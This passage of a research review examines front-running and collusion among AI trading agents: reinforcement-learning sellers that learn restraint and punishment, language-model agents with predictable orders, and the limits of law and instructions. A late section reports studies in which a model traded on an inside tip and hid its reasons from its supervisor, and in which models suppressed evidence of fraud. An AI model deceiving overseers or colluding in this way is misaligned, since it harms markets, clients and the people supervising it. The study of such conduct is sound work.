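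Hens, Schenk-Hoppé and Lensberg (2018), in *Front-Running and Market Quality*, added front-runners to a market in which investment styles compete for clients. Speculators lost heavily, while passive investors were almost unaffected. Clients moved towards holding the whole market, and trading fell sharply, but most measures of market quality hardly changed.

Xu and Cheng's noise traders, by contrast, keep trading however much they lose. If losing traders can leave, front-runners reduce the number of orders they can profit from, which may limit the damage in the long run even when each order costs more.

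### How far the experiments match the models

The table sets the experiments against the four conditions on which Xu and Cheng's results depend.

| Experiment | Early orders to hide among | Forecast of the large order | Cost of holding inventory | Market makers that update beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friedrich and Teichmann | None, only one round | No anticipator | None | Yes |
| Jafree and colleagues | Many, between slices | Told its presence and direction, but had no clock | A small fee on closing positions | No, other orders follow statistical rules |
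| Cheridito and colleagues | None, market makers act after seeing each round's orders | Learned by meeting the same buyer in training | None for market makers | They adapt, but their reward ignores the asset's value |
| Mohl and colleagues | Many, from real data | Not told | Tested with and without a penalty | No, the replayed orders don't react |
| Tsaknaki and colleagues | None, the agent trades alone | No large order | Must end with no position | No, price impact follows a formula |
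| Cheridito and Weiss | Many, from simulated traders | No large order | A penalty and a final limit | No, other traders follow fixed rules |

The biggest gap is in the last column. In Xu and Cheng's market, whether the large trader gains or loses depends on what the market maker infers from early trades. Only one experiment here has a market maker that learns to price the asset correctly, and that experiment has no anticipator.

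Filling the gap could take little computing power, since Friedrich and Teichmann needed only a laptop. One could add an early round of trading to their market, give a third agent a forecast of the informed trader's order, and train all three in turn. In theory, the anticipator should buy 37% of the order in advance when early and late noise are equal and the forecast is perfect, and the large trader should switch from gaining to losing as early noise becomes scarce. Replacing the forecast with a random number would show how much of any effect came from foresight. Dropping the requirement to unwind, and varying the inventory penalty instead, would show whether a trained agent chooses to sell to the large trader or to compete with it.

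## Trained agents executing large orders against each other

When two large traders have to sell the same asset over the same hours, each can trade in anticipation of the other. Each trader's sales will lower the price, so each wants to sell first. Researchers have trained pairs of agents in this situation, and many pairs competed less fiercely than theory predicts.

### Why each seller wants to go first

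Most of the experiments use a two-seller version of Almgren and Chriss's model. Each agent starts with 100 units of an asset priced at $10 and must sell them all within ten periods. In each period, both agents decide how much to sell. If they sell V units between them and the last price was S, they receive

S − aV

for each unit, and the price then moves to

S − κV

plus some random noise. With the usual settings, a = 0.002 and κ = 0.001, every 10 units sold take 2 cents off the price of that period's sales and 1 cent off all later prices. Neither agent has private information.

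If both agents sell 10 units in every period, as in a TWAP schedule, each has a shortfall of $13 on its $1,000 holding. No other pair of schedules has a lower combined shortfall. But an agent that knows its rival will do this can sell 25 units in the first period and about 3.3 fewer each period after that, buying a few back at the end. This reduces its shortfall to $11.63 and raises its rival's to $15.75.

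When both agents try to get ahead, neither succeeds. Moving a sale one period earlier avoids the price fall that the rival's sales are about to cause, but it also adds to a period in which both are already selling heavily. In the Nash equilibrium, these effects balance:

κvₜ = (3a − κ)(vₜ − vₜ₊₁)

Here vₜ is the amount each agent sells in period t. With the settings above, each agent sells 22 units in the first period, then 20% less each period than in the one before, ending with 3. Each pays $14.14.

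That calculation assumes that both agents commit to a schedule in advance. If they can react to each other, they rush even more. An agent that starts fast has less left to sell, so its rival has less to get ahead of and slows down. This gives both agents a second reason to start fast. Each sells 27 units in the first period and pays $14.90.

| How the agents sell | First agent's cost | Second agent's cost |
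|---|---|---|
| Both in equal slices | $13.00 | $13.00 |
| First agent exploits the second's equal slices | $11.63 | $15.75 |
| Nash equilibrium, schedules fixed in advance | $14.14 | $14.14 |
| Nash equilibrium, agents can react | $14.90 | $14.90 |

Each agent is front-running in the broad sense, trading ahead of sales it expects the other to make. Both have to sell, so neither can help the other as a round-tripper would, except by buying back late in the game.

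### An early experiment

Bao and Liu (2019), in *Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning for Liquidation Strategy Analysis*, gave two agents 500,000 shares each of a $50 stock and 60 days to sell them. One agent was averse to price risk and would have finished in about 20 days without a competitor. When it trained against a competitor that sold the same number of shares every day, it learned to sell everything within two days. Bao and Liu explained that the agent avoided unnecessary risk and left the competitor to bear the fall in price.

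The agent seems to have overreacted. With the paper's price-impact settings, selling 250,000 shares a day for two days costs more than $300,000 in temporary impact. The competitor's entire order could have reduced the value of the agent's shares by only about $62,500. Even counting the price risk it avoided, the agent probably paid more than it saved. Bao and Liu acknowledge that their best result after training cost about 20% more than the theoretical optimum.

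A separate test made the agents rivals. Whichever agent earned the lower reward in a step had the other's reward subtracted from its own. The agents' total cost roughly doubled, and both did worse than when each had tried only to reduce its own costs. One of them learned to sell everything on the first day. A firm that rewards its agent for beating competitors could therefore start a race that harms its own clients, but this test can't show how agents behave when they are rewarded only for reducing their own costs.

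### Restraint in some pairs, predation in others

In *Deviations from the Nash equilibrium in a two-player optimal execution game*, first circulated in 2024, Lillo and Macrì (2026) trained 20 pairs of agents at each of three levels of price noise. The agents used double deep Q-learning, in which a neural network estimates how much each possible sale will eventually earn. Each agent saw the time, its own remaining units and the latest price, but not the other agent's holdings or sales. Its reward depended only on its own proceeds.

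With almost no noise, most pairs reached a supra-competitive outcome, in which both agents paid less than in the Nash equilibrium. Their costs were often close to the cost of trading in equal slices.

With moderate noise, only about half the pairs beat the Nash cost together. In most of the others, one agent sold faster and paid less than the Nash cost, while the slower one paid more. Lillo and Macrì call these outcomes predatory. At the highest noise level, the slower seller also generally paid more, although many pairs still beat the Nash cost together.

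Averaging across pairs hides the predation. At every noise level, the average schedule was close to selling equal amounts in each period, but one agent that sells early and another that sells late also average out to steady selling.

The faster agent had met the same opponent in thousands of training sessions, so it could learn that selling early earned more. It did not have to forecast anything or detect the opponent's order during the session. A trading firm that meets a different mix of orders every day would find this harder to learn.

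The way the agents explored might have favoured restraint, because the random sales they tried during training were centred on equal slices. Lillo and Macrì therefore repeated the experiment with random sales centred on the Nash schedule, and the average schedule was still close to equal slices. They also had one agent follow the Nash schedule throughout, and the other learned to follow it too, so the agents could evidently learn to compete against an opponent that always competed.

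The amounts at stake were small. In Lillo and Macrì's market, trading in equal slices cost about 2% to 3% less than following the Nash schedule they used for comparison.

### What memory adds

Koulouris and Campajola (2026), in *Memory-Induced Supra-Competitive Outcomes Between Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents in Optimal Trade Execution*, noticed that this comparison uses the wrong Nash schedule. In Lillo and Macrì's simulation, an agent's temporary impact depends only on its own sales, but their Nash schedule comes from a model in which temporary impact depends on both agents' sales. The correct schedule has more selling at the start and a higher cost. Pairs that beat the original schedule therefore beat the correct one too, and some of the slower sellers that appeared to be victims may also have paid less than the correct Nash cost.

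Koulouris and Campajola then tested what agents need to learn restraint. Their agents moved at the same time, and their random sales were not centred on equal slices. Agents that had to fix their whole schedule in advance learned to sell at close to the Nash pace. So did agents that could see the current price, the time and their own remaining units. These agents hardly used the price, and redesigning their networks to give it more weight made no consistent difference.

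When agents could remember earlier prices and their own earlier sales from the same session, both agents in many pairs now paid less than the Nash benchmark, though more than with equal slices. They started at close to the Nash pace, then slowed down as they built a history. Training them for up to 60,000 sessions instead of 10,000 did not bring them closer to equal slices.

With almost no price noise, an agent doesn't need a memory to work out how much its rival has sold. If the price has fallen by 6 cents, the two have sold 60 units between them, so an agent that has sold 25 can deduce that its rival has sold 35. With a memory, the agent could also tell when its rival sold, which it would need to know to respond to one unusually large sale.

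The agents' reward complicates this finding. As printed in the paper, it charges each agent twice for the temporary impact of its own sales, which encourages even selling. With the extra charge included, the equilibrium cost is about $13.40 by the paper's measure, below the paper's benchmark of $13.66, so agents could beat the benchmark without any restraint. Most agents without a memory had the same reward and did not beat the benchmark, so memory did matter, but it may have helped agents find this equilibrium rather than do better than it.

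### Punishment for selling early

Koulouris and Campajola removed the extra charge in a second paper, which looked for the mechanism behind the restraint. Koulouris and Campajola (2026), in *Beyond Supra-Competitive Outcomes*, kept the 100 units each, the ten periods and the near-absence of price noise. They again gave the agents a memory of the current session, but used a different learning method, which adjusts the agent's policy in small steps. The experiment went as follows:

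1. They trained ten pairs for 40,000 sessions each. In all ten, both agents paid less than in the Nash equilibrium for agents that can react, and more than with equal slices.
2. They averaged the agents' schedules and had a program follow the average regardless of what happened. New agents trained against this program found a cheaper way to sell in all ten attempts.
3. They went back to the original pairs and switched off learning. They forced one agent, the deviator, to open with the first sale from the new agents' average schedule, then let it return to its own policy.
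4. They compared the deviator's cost when its rival responded freely with its cost when the rival kept to its usual schedule.

When the rivals could respond, they sold more in periods two to five and less towards the end. The deviator still held most of its units then, so the extra early sales lowered the prices it received. The rivals' own costs hardly changed on average.

Koulouris and Campajola used two checks to decide whether this response amounted to effective punishment. The first is whether the response costs the deviator at least as much as it would have gained had its rival not responded. If so, selling early does not pay. The cost exceeded the gain in all 10,000 paired tests.

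The second check is whether the rival changed its schedule enough to account for the damage. The price impact and the number of units the deviator has left determine the most that the deviator can lose when the rival shifts one unit from a late period to an early one. Multiplying that maximum by the number of units the rival shifted gives an upper limit on the damage. This limit must be at least as large as the deviator's gain, after allowing for the deviator's own later adjustments, and it was in every case.

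The second check adds little evidence, because any response that passes the first must also pass the second. It mainly confirms that the measurements are consistent. The 10,000 tests also amount to only about 20 different cases. Each agent in the ten pairs took a turn as the deviator, and each case was repeated 500 times. The repetitions are nearly identical because there was almost no noise and there were no random choices.

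The rival's response was also tiny. It changed its sales by less than 0.1 units per period on average, and even if it shifted 0.3 units from the end of the session to the beginning, the deviator would lose less than 3 cents. The deviator's gain must have been smaller than that, since this punishment wiped it out. By comparison, an agent could gain $1.37 by fully exploiting a rival that sold in equal slices. The tests do not show whether the agents would also deter larger or later deviations.

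The direction of the response supports the punishment interpretation. In the Nash equilibrium for agents that can react, if one agent sells an extra unit in the first period, its rival sells about 0.14 units less in the second. The trained agents instead responded by selling more.

### Collusion or incomplete learning?

Lillo and Macrì were cautious about calling their result collusion. They cited the economist Joseph Harrington's definition, in which firms collude when they use strategies that reward each other for keeping to a supra-competitive outcome and punish each other for departing from it. They found low costs but no clear evidence of punishment, and suggested looking for it by forcing an agent to deviate. Koulouris and Campajola's second experiment supplies some of that evidence.

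Ibrahim Abada and Xavier Lambin have a different explanation for results like these. According to Lillo and Macrì, they studied learning agents in electricity markets and suspected that the agents appeared to collude because they had not explored enough alternatives. A later paper with Nikolay Tchakarov found that simple algorithms can get stuck in cooperation if they stop experimenting too early, while more sophisticated ones avoid it. In Colliard's *AI trading algorithms can make markets less competitive*, algorithms that set prices in securities markets similarly stop exploring too soon and settle on uncompetitive prices.

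Punishment alone does not settle this disagreement. Abada and Lambin also saw their agents punish deviations, but still suspected that poor exploration was the cause of the high prices. In separate work, Lambin argued that agents that experiment at the same time and learn slowly can produce both high prices and apparent punishment, even without memory.

Koulouris and Campajola reply that their agents kept experimenting throughout training. In every period where the agents had a choice, they tried selling both more and less than the Nash amount, and in all ten pairs their costs repeatedly came close to the Nash cost. The agents therefore encountered competitive behaviour, but they may not have explored it thoroughly, because a schedule consists of many sales and an agent can try each one without ever trying the best combination.

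Better evidence comes from the new agents trained against the fixed program, which found a profitable way to deviate using the same learning method and the same amount of exploration as the original agents. So the original agents probably did not miss it merely because they explored too little. But the new agents had an easier task, because their opponent never changed, while each original agent faced an opponent that was also learning.

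Other evidence fits the incomplete-learning explanation better. Fully rational agents could not sustain restraint in this game, because they must sell whatever they have left in the last period. In the period before it, neither agent can be punished later, so each sells the amount that suits it best. Knowing this, they have no reason to hold back in the period before that either, and the same reasoning applies back to the first period. Human traders can punish each other the next time they meet, but these agents remember nothing from earlier sessions.

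Koulouris and Campajola also tried thousands of schedules close to the one the punishing agent chose, and found some that would have reduced its own cost while hurting the deviator less. They see this as a sign that the agents had learned to punish. But an agent that fully optimised its own reward would have chosen one of those schedules, so its threat of punishment would not have been credible.

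During training, sales resembling the tested deviation became more common until about session 18,000 and then less common. Koulouris and Campajola suggest that punishment had begun to deter them. But random experimentation was also falling steadily until session 30,000, which would make unusual first sales rarer even without punishment.

A more direct test would freeze one agent's policy, so that it still responds but no longer learns, and train a new opponent against it for as long as necessary. If the new opponent could not reduce its cost below that of the original pair, the frozen agent's responses would be enough to deter even a patient rival. If it could, further training of both agents might end the restraint.

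### Informed traders who learn to hold back

A formula sets the price impact in the two-seller game, so the impact doesn't depend on whether the market maker believes the sellers know something. *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) studies learning traders in a market closer to Kyle's. It repeats Kyle's one-round market many times, with a new asset in each round and at least two informed traders who know its value.

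Dou and colleagues also added investors who buy when the price falls below the asset's average value and ignore what the order flow might reveal. Their market maker tries to avoid both holding inventory and setting the wrong price. The price depends mainly on supply and demand when there are many of these investors, and behaves much as it does in Kyle's model when there are few.

Informed traders earn more in total if they all trade less. In the $50 share example, ten competing informed traders would expect to make about $575 each under Kyle's original equations, compared with $1,000 each if they traded as one. But any one of them could earn more for a while by trading more than the others.

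Dou and colleagues replaced the informed traders with Q-learning agents. The agents could see the previous round's price and asset value and the current asset value, but they could not communicate. They consistently earned more than they would have in the Nash equilibrium, and learned to trade less aggressively in two different ways.

The first relied on the price to reveal whether anyone had traded heavily. At the start of training, the agents often chose orders at random, and trading heavily against such opponents was profitable. Once they were all trading heavily, their profits fell. By occasionally experimenting, they then learned that smaller orders earned more after rounds in which the price had reacted only moderately to the asset's value. Small orders led to further moderate price reactions, so the pattern sustained itself. After a strong price reaction, the agents went back to trading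 heavily, which punished whoever had caused it. Dou and colleagues call this collusion through "artificial intelligence".

The second way, which they call "artificial stupidity", comes from agents reacting badly to luck. This is probably also why the lone Q-learning trader in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* placed orders that were too small. An agent that loses money on a large order because noise traders happened to buy at the same time will rarely place another. An agent that gets lucky with a large order repeats it and soon learns that it is less profitable than it seemed. Large orders are the most exposed to luck, so over time all the agents come to favour small ones.

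| | Restraint through prices | Restraint through bad luck |
|---|---|---|
| Where it arises | Little noise and many investors who ignore order flow | Most other markets |
| More noise trading | Weakens it | Strengthens it |
| Fewer informed traders | Strengthens it | Strengthens it |
| More weight on future profits | Strengthens it | Has little effect |

More noise therefore weakens one kind of restraint, because it makes it harder to tell from the price whether a rival has traded heavily, but strengthens the other by producing more of the unlucky results that discourage agents from placing large orders.

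Dou and colleagues proved that informed traders cannot use prices to sustain mutual restraint when few investors ignore order flow, however little noise there is. Informed traders in such a market already trade cautiously to avoid revealing what they know, so prices carry too little information about what each of them did. In Xu and Cheng's models of front-running, a market maker also sets prices from order flow, and no investors ignore it. If trained agents held back in a market like theirs, faulty learning would be a more likely reason than restraint sustained through prices.

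Agents that share a bias may not correct one another. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) warns that agents trained on similar data, or running the same model, may make the same mistakes. Markets can work well with naive traders if their errors are independent, but not necessarily if they are correlated.

The two-seller experiments more closely resemble the markets in which restraint works through prices, because they contain little noise. Even in Lillo and Macrì's noisiest market, a typical random price change was 1 cent per period, while the agents' own sales moved the price by 2 cents if they sold in equal slices. Real orders are usually harder to distinguish from noise. Koulouris and Campajola say researchers should test whether punishment survives stronger noise and more agents.

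Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to calling any of this collusion, because colluding normally means having a secret agreement and Dou and colleagues say their agents had no agreement, communication or intent. Dou and colleagues instead define collusion by its results: higher profits that each trader could briefly increase at the others' expense. Under Harrington's definition, restraint enforced through prices would count as collusion, but restraint learned from bad luck would not, because nobody punishes anyone.

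How long the restraint would last also depends on its cause. Agents that hold back to avoid punishment might compete again if noise concealed their trades. If they hold back because they learned badly, better training or a different learning algorithm might lead them to start competing.

### Who pays for restraint

In the two-seller game, if both agents sell in equal slices instead of following the Nash equilibrium for agents that can react, they save a total of $3.80, and the buyers pay that much more for the same 200 units. Apart from noise, the price falls by 20 cents either way, but it falls more gradually with equal slices, so the buyers get fewer units at low prices.

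Lillo and Macrì argue that slower selling also harms other traders because prices take longer to reflect the sellers' information. This concern is reasonable if the sellers know something about the asset. If they are pension funds raising cash, their orders contain no such information, and selling more evenly could avoid an unnecessary early drop in price.

The harm is clearer when informed traders hold back. Dou and colleagues found that the more the agents earned above the Nash level, the less liquid the market became and the further prices were from the asset's value, whichever kind of restraint was responsible. Kyle's original equations indicate the size of the effect. If two informed traders in the $50 share example stop competing and trade as one, the noise traders' average loss rises from about $9,400 to $10,000.

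## Whether AI agents would front-run one another, premise by premise

The two-seller experiments guaranteed that the agents would meet. The argument that AI agents in real markets will front-run one another's planned trades needs five premises:

1. Several AI agents execute large orders in the same market.
2. One of them can predict another's order.
3. It can act in time.
4. Trading ahead pays, after the agent's own price impact and competition from other anticipators.
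5. Nothing stops it.

A further claim, that the large trader loses money, does not follow from these premises and needs its own evidence.

### Who uses AI agents to trade

By late 2026, language-model agents were trading for the public in large numbers. *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* (Roberts, 2026) reports that in September the brokerage Robinhood offered agents running OpenAI and Anthropic models to all of its roughly 29 million customers. More than 150,000 customers had already opened agent accounts through an earlier, more technical version, and agents were transacting on the platform nearly 30 million times a day. That is about 200 times a day per account, so the figure presumably includes much besides completed trades. *Interactive Brokers rolls outs natural language AI trading interface* (Bulusu, 2026) reports that in October Interactive Brokers introduced a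 service that lets connected AI systems submit orders without the customer approving each one.

If a customer tells an agent to buy $200 of Ford shares, the order is too small to be worth front-running. Large orders mostly come from institutions, which give AI less freedom. Nearly half of the firms in one survey had generative AI in production (Lyudvig, 2026, *AI Adoption Accelerates in Capital Markets, but Autonomy Remains Limited*), but human traders still consider agentic traders "a long way off", partly because an agent might go rogue (St. Clair, 2026, *Agentic traders 'a long way off', say their human counterparts*). Gong (2026), in *AI Agents in Financial Markets*, expects "bounded autonomy" in the near term, with AI confined to supervised assistance, monitoring and constrained execution.

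Constrained execution is enough for the first premise, though. If a person decides to buy 500,000 shares and an AI agent chooses how to slice the order, a rival can still try to predict the slices. *AI Expands Scope of Buy-Side Trading* (Lyudvig, 2026) reports that the asset manager Acadian already combines AI-driven execution with human oversight. It is unclear how many other institutions do.

Trades by many small agents can also add up to a large order. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) describes 3,505 vaults, or customer accounts, each run by a copy of the same language model. The vaults traded 12 cryptocurrency tokens with real money for three weeks in early 2026. On 1 March, 1,544 of them bought the same token within an hour. The average trade across all the vaults was worth about $67, so if each of these vaults made one average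 purchase, together they bought about $100,000 of the token. That is about a third of the average institutional order in Beason and Wahal's data, in a much smaller market. Nobody planned this combined order, but another trader could still have tried to buy ahead of it.

### Predicting another agent's order

The simplest way to predict an order is to recognise its schedule, and language models do not necessarily make schedules less regular. In *Can Large Language Models Execute Parent Orders?*, Shen, Xu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4 and a DeepSeek model execute orders in a backtest on Shenzhen stock data. The model divided each order between five-minute slots, then adjusted the amount minute by minute. The surrounding software kept trading close to an equal split over time (TWAP). It gave an equal split at least 70% of the weight when dividing the order between slots, and it required each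 minute's trade to be between half and one and a half times the equal slice. A rival that recognised the order early could have predicted the rest fairly well without using a language model.

The two models beat TWAP by 0.5 and 1.0 basis points on average, but in the backtest the agents' orders had no effect on prices and no rivals were watching. In real markets, the extra cost that Sağlam found for unusually predictable orders would exceed the gain.

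An agent that runs the same model as a rival has a different way to forecast the rival's orders. Li and Bandyopadhyay (2026), in *Shared Models, Selective Trading, and Order Flow*, studied how an agent's model affects its orders. Their simulated market had 15 agents, with five running each of three small open models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Mistral 7B). In each of 25 rounds, agents received their own goals and holdings, recent market data and any company news, then chose to buy, sell or hold. They could not see the other agents' reasoning or which models they ran.

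The researchers also ran markets in which all the agents used the same model. When the news was that a company would issue new shares, every all-Mistral market produced only buy orders over the next few rounds, and every all-Qwen market produced only sell orders. In the mixed markets, all the orders went one way in only 4 of 30 cases. Anyone who knew which model the agents in a single-model market used could therefore have predicted the direction of trading after this announcement.

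The wording of the news also affected trading. Mistral agents traded at 75% of their opportunities when an announcement of layoffs explained the decision, compared with 14% when it only stated the facts. Across all the mixed markets, a surplus of 54 sell orders became a surplus of 55 buy orders.

Li and Bandyopadhyay then tested six new events, with 1,500 pairs of markets for each and a statistical test chosen in advance. Adding one favourable and one unfavourable comment to the same facts changed which models traded. But when they repeated the experiment with differently worded comments, trading shifted towards and away from the same models in only three of the six events. A forecaster would therefore need the text its rival was reading, or something very close to it.

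Even a copy with all the same information would not reproduce the rival's order exactly, because language models usually choose their words partly at random. Suppose that in a given situation the model's order has a standard deviation of s shares. If a trader runs a copy once and uses the result as its forecast, the error has a variance of 2s², because both orders vary. Averaging n runs reduces the variance to

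s²(1 + 1/n)

which never falls below s², however many copies the trader runs.

The combined order of many agents is easier to predict than one agent's order. If the model orders 100 shares on average, with a standard deviation of 100, a forecast of one agent's order will typically be off by about the size of the order. For 1,500 agents whose random choices are independent, the expected total is 150,000 shares and the typical error is about 3,900, or less than 3%. In the demonstration Roberts describes, Robinhood's customers could choose from only three models, so a forecaster would have few to try.

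Different models can also behave alike. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) gave seven models 64 market scenarios and removed the part of each model's trading that responded to the gap between price and value. The remaining trading was still correlated, more strongly between more capable models. Whether two models came from the same company made no significant difference. The paper's figures imply an average correlation of about 0.5, so one model's remaining trading would predict about a quarter of the variation in another's. *LLM Trading* (Henning, Ojha and colleagues, 2025) found experimentally that language models' trading strategies varied less than people's. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) cites a letter in which US lawmakers Foster and Sherman asked the SEC's chair about herding by AI agents at brokerages.

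The main objection to all these forecasts is that a rival's private instructions may matter more than its model. Barton and colleagues also studied a system in which customers' agents traded cryptocurrency derivatives, mostly with pretend money. Each agent's leverage (the size of its position relative to the money backing it) depended mainly on its customer's settings and instructions, which a rival could not see.

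But a rival could have predicted which assets these agents would favour from the screen they all saw. It listed the top three assets by gains, by losses and by trading volume. These nine assets accounted for 46.5% of new positions, compared with 8.9% if the agents had chosen at random. The third-biggest gainer attracted about 75% more new positions than the fourth-biggest, which the screen left out, although market conditions for the two were much the same.

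Messages between agents could reveal far more, for example when one asks another for a price. The agents in these experiments could not message each other, so there is little evidence on what agents would reveal this way. A large trader that expected others to trade on its messages would also have reason to lie.

### Acting in time

Language models trade slowly. The vaults in Barton and colleagues' first system made a decision about every five minutes. Agents in the second were scheduled to run every 15 minutes to four hours, though they could also set triggers. Neither system could compete on speed with the bots that sandwich trades on blockchains, or with high-frequency traders reacting to the same news.

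Large institutional orders leave more time to act. An agent that decides every five minutes can act about 16 times during an 84-minute order, the average length in Beason and Wahal's data, and about 50 times during the average order in the Swedish study. Trained agents don't have this difficulty, because a small neural network can choose an order in well under a millisecond.

The harder problem for a language-model agent is that faster programs monitor the same market data. By the time it detects a series of purchases, a conventional program has probably detected them too and moved the price. To get ahead, the agent would need information that those programs don't use, such as a rival's messages or how other agents running the same model are likely to react to a news story. It could then pass its forecast to a faster program to place the orders.

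Getting ahead of a crowd is even harder for one of its members, because an agent that reads the same news on the same five-minute cycle as 1,500 others has no reliable head start. Someone would get a head start by running the model as soon as the news appeared.

### Whether trading ahead would pay

A correct forecast does not guarantee a profit. Suppose the pension fund's order for 500,000 shares executes all at once and permanently raises the price by $0.10, and that all other trades have the same impact per share. Anticipators buy first and sell while the fund is buying. The table compares three cases, with prices relative to the starting price.

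| Anticipators | Each buys | Price paid | Price received | Profit for each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 250,000 shares | +$0.05 | +$0.10 | $12,500 |
| Ten that allow for one another | 45,000 shares | +$0.09 | +$0.10 | $410 |
| Ten that each expect to be alone | 250,000 shares | +$0.50 | +$0.10 | −$100,000 |

In the last case, the anticipators buy five times as many shares as the fund wants and have to sell most of them to someone else. Copies of one model seem especially likely to make this mistake, because they would tend to spot the same order and respond the same way. Sharing a model therefore makes it riskier to trade on a prediction about a rival, even though the rival is easier to predict.

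An agent might avoid the mistake by learning or by reasoning. A trained agent can learn from its rewards how much to buy, as some in the two-seller game learned to sell early, but only if it practises against other anticipators. A language-model agent could work out the strategy the first time it saw signs of an order, since its training text included explanations of how large orders move prices. Current language models could solve the equations in Xu and Cheng's model if asked, but it is less certain that they would trade well without being asked.

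Struski, Swistak and colleagues (2026), in *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs*, tested LLMs' trading skill by repeating an experiment from 1962. Eleven buyers and eleven sellers post offers for a good, each knowing only what it is worth to them. In equilibrium there are six trades at $2, and human traders got close within five rounds. The table shows the fifth round. Price dispersion is the typical distance of prices from $2, as a percentage, and the last column is the share of the possible gains from trade that the traders achieved.

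| Traders | Trades | Average price | Price dispersion | Gains achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 6 | $2.03 | 3.5% | not reported |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 6.2 | $2.13 | 11.7% | 91% |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.5 | $1.82 | 15.6% | 67% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.1 | $2.24 | 28.1% | 72% |

GPT-5.4 agents often kept improving their offers by one cent without ever closing a deal. An anticipator that did this would still be negotiating when the large order arrived.

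Agents do better when told what the asset is worth. In simulations by Ross and colleagues, prices stayed closer to the asset's value when language models replaced more of the noise traders. The researchers then gave every agent a stream of comments claiming that the stated value was 25% to 30% too high. With only language models trading, pricing errors grew to five to seven times those with noise traders alone. Agents would probably also act on a tip about a rival's order, but they might act just as readily on a false one.

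Newer models sometimes make a good forecast and then fail to use it. *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (2026) tested 16 frontier models in a simulation of buying fresh produce. Only GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 beat a fixed buying rule on average. In 136 cases a model wrote down a forecast of demand, and in 107 of those it stocked less than 60% of the forecast amount. An anticipator that did the same would buy too little ahead of an order.

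Results from simulated stock markets suggest otherwise. In *Dissecting AI Trading*, Ouyang and Sui (2026) ran agents on 14 models in a market where a share was always worth 14 units. The agents' trades closely followed their stated price forecasts. During bubbles, some agents wrote that they were chasing momentum or "riding the bubble", buying an overpriced share in the hope of selling it for even more. This resembles the reasoning behind front-running, because in both cases the profit comes from purchases that others have yet to make.

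Agents trading at real prices have mostly done badly. In Barton and colleagues' first system, only 16% of vaults finished with a profit. The fee was 2.3% per trade, so the price had to rise by about 4.8% for an agent to break even on buying and then selling. In the second system, 43% of positions were at least 3% ahead at some point within a day, but about half of those ended with a loss. A round-tripper needs better timing than this, because it has to sell while the large order is still supporting the price.

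*LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (2026) found no run with significant alpha, meaning a return beyond what an agent's exposure to the market would explain. But its agents had only public prices and headlines, and the paper treats an agent with an edge of its own as a different case. Advance knowledge of a rival's order is such an edge. The poor results make it doubtful that general-purpose agents would discover profitable front-running on their own, but they are weaker evidence about an agent whose operator supplied the forecast and the strategy.

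### What might stop an agent

The law generally forbids trading on a client's confidential order, but not on a forecast from public data. An agent could therefore obey the law and refuse every illegal request, yet still trade ahead of its rivals.

Researchers have mostly tested conduct that is clearly wrong. In a 2023 simulation by Scheurer and colleagues, GPT-4 played an investment manager, traded on an inside tip and then hid its reasons from its supervisor. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) points out that the prompt supplied the role and the pressure to perform, so the result does not show that the model had a deceptive goal of its own.

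Some newer models behave better in the same scenario. Aithos reran it on seven models, mostly from 2025, in *minor wording changes produce major shifts in ai behavior*. The GPT and Claude models always refused to trade on the tip, while the DeepSeek, Llama, Mistral and Qwen models often traded on it. Small details could change how often a model broke the rules. Llama 3.3 did so in 43% of trials when its employer was called Meridian Partners and in 88% when the employer was called Phoenix Asset Management. The Qwen model in this test was a version of the one that ran the 3,505 vaults.

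Refusing was also relatively easy in that scenario, because the tip came with a warning that management would be unhappy about insider trading. A rival's order in a shared log file might come with no warning, so an agent would have to work out that the information was confidential before it could refuse to trade on it.

Results from other tests are mixed. *TradeGauntlet* (Nandi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) reports that two recent Claude models triggered no conduct alerts while executing a large buy order, and that one of them refused every request to design manipulative trades. *I must delete the evidence* (Rivasseau and Fung, 2026) found that most of 16 recent models suppressed evidence of fraud and harm to protect a company's profits, although some resisted.

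Anthropic (2026) distinguishes harmful compliance, where a model carries out a harmful request, from agentic misalignment, where it pursues motives of its own. Either could lead an agent to front-run, but an agent told only to make money might also trade ahead of a rival because it judged this an ordinary, lawful way to do its job.

An operator can forbid front-running in the agent's instructions. Ouyang and Sui found that prompts aimed at particular biases made bubbles larger or smaller, so instructions can change how agents trade. But they are not always reliable. In Barton and colleagues' second system, some agents worked out how far the price could move before they would be forced to close a position. They took positions of the same size anyway, and had to close them more often than agents that had not done the calculation. Barton and colleagues conclude that limits belong in the software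 that handles orders. Such a limit could block trades in any asset for which the firm holds a client's pending order, but blocking trades based on forecasts from public data would also block a lot of ordinary trading.

A trained agent has no instructions to follow and no notion of misconduct that would make it refuse, so only its data, permitted actions and reward restrain it. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that some developers now also train language models directly on trading rewards. Such a model might understand that front-running a client is wrong and still learn that it is profitable. It is unclear whether refusals learned earlier would persist after this training.

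Supervisors would have trouble telling afterwards why an agent traded. Ren and colleagues note that order records show what an agent did but not why, and that an agent's own explanation can be wrong. None of the studies they reviewed recorded everything needed to reconstruct a single decision. US banking guidance on model risk, revised in April 2026, does not cover agentic AI, while the European securities regulator holds firms fully responsible for algorithms they get from others.

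No published experiment appears to have shown a language-model agent a rival's pending order and recorded whether it traded first. Such a test would be cheap to run. In separate trials, researchers could reveal the order to the same agent through a pattern in public trades, a message from the rival or a leaked file. A control trial with no rival order would show how much the agent buys anyway. Comparing the public pattern with the leaked file would show whether the source of the information affects the agent's trading, and adding other traders who anticipate the order would show whether the agent adjusts for competition.

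### Whether the rival would lose

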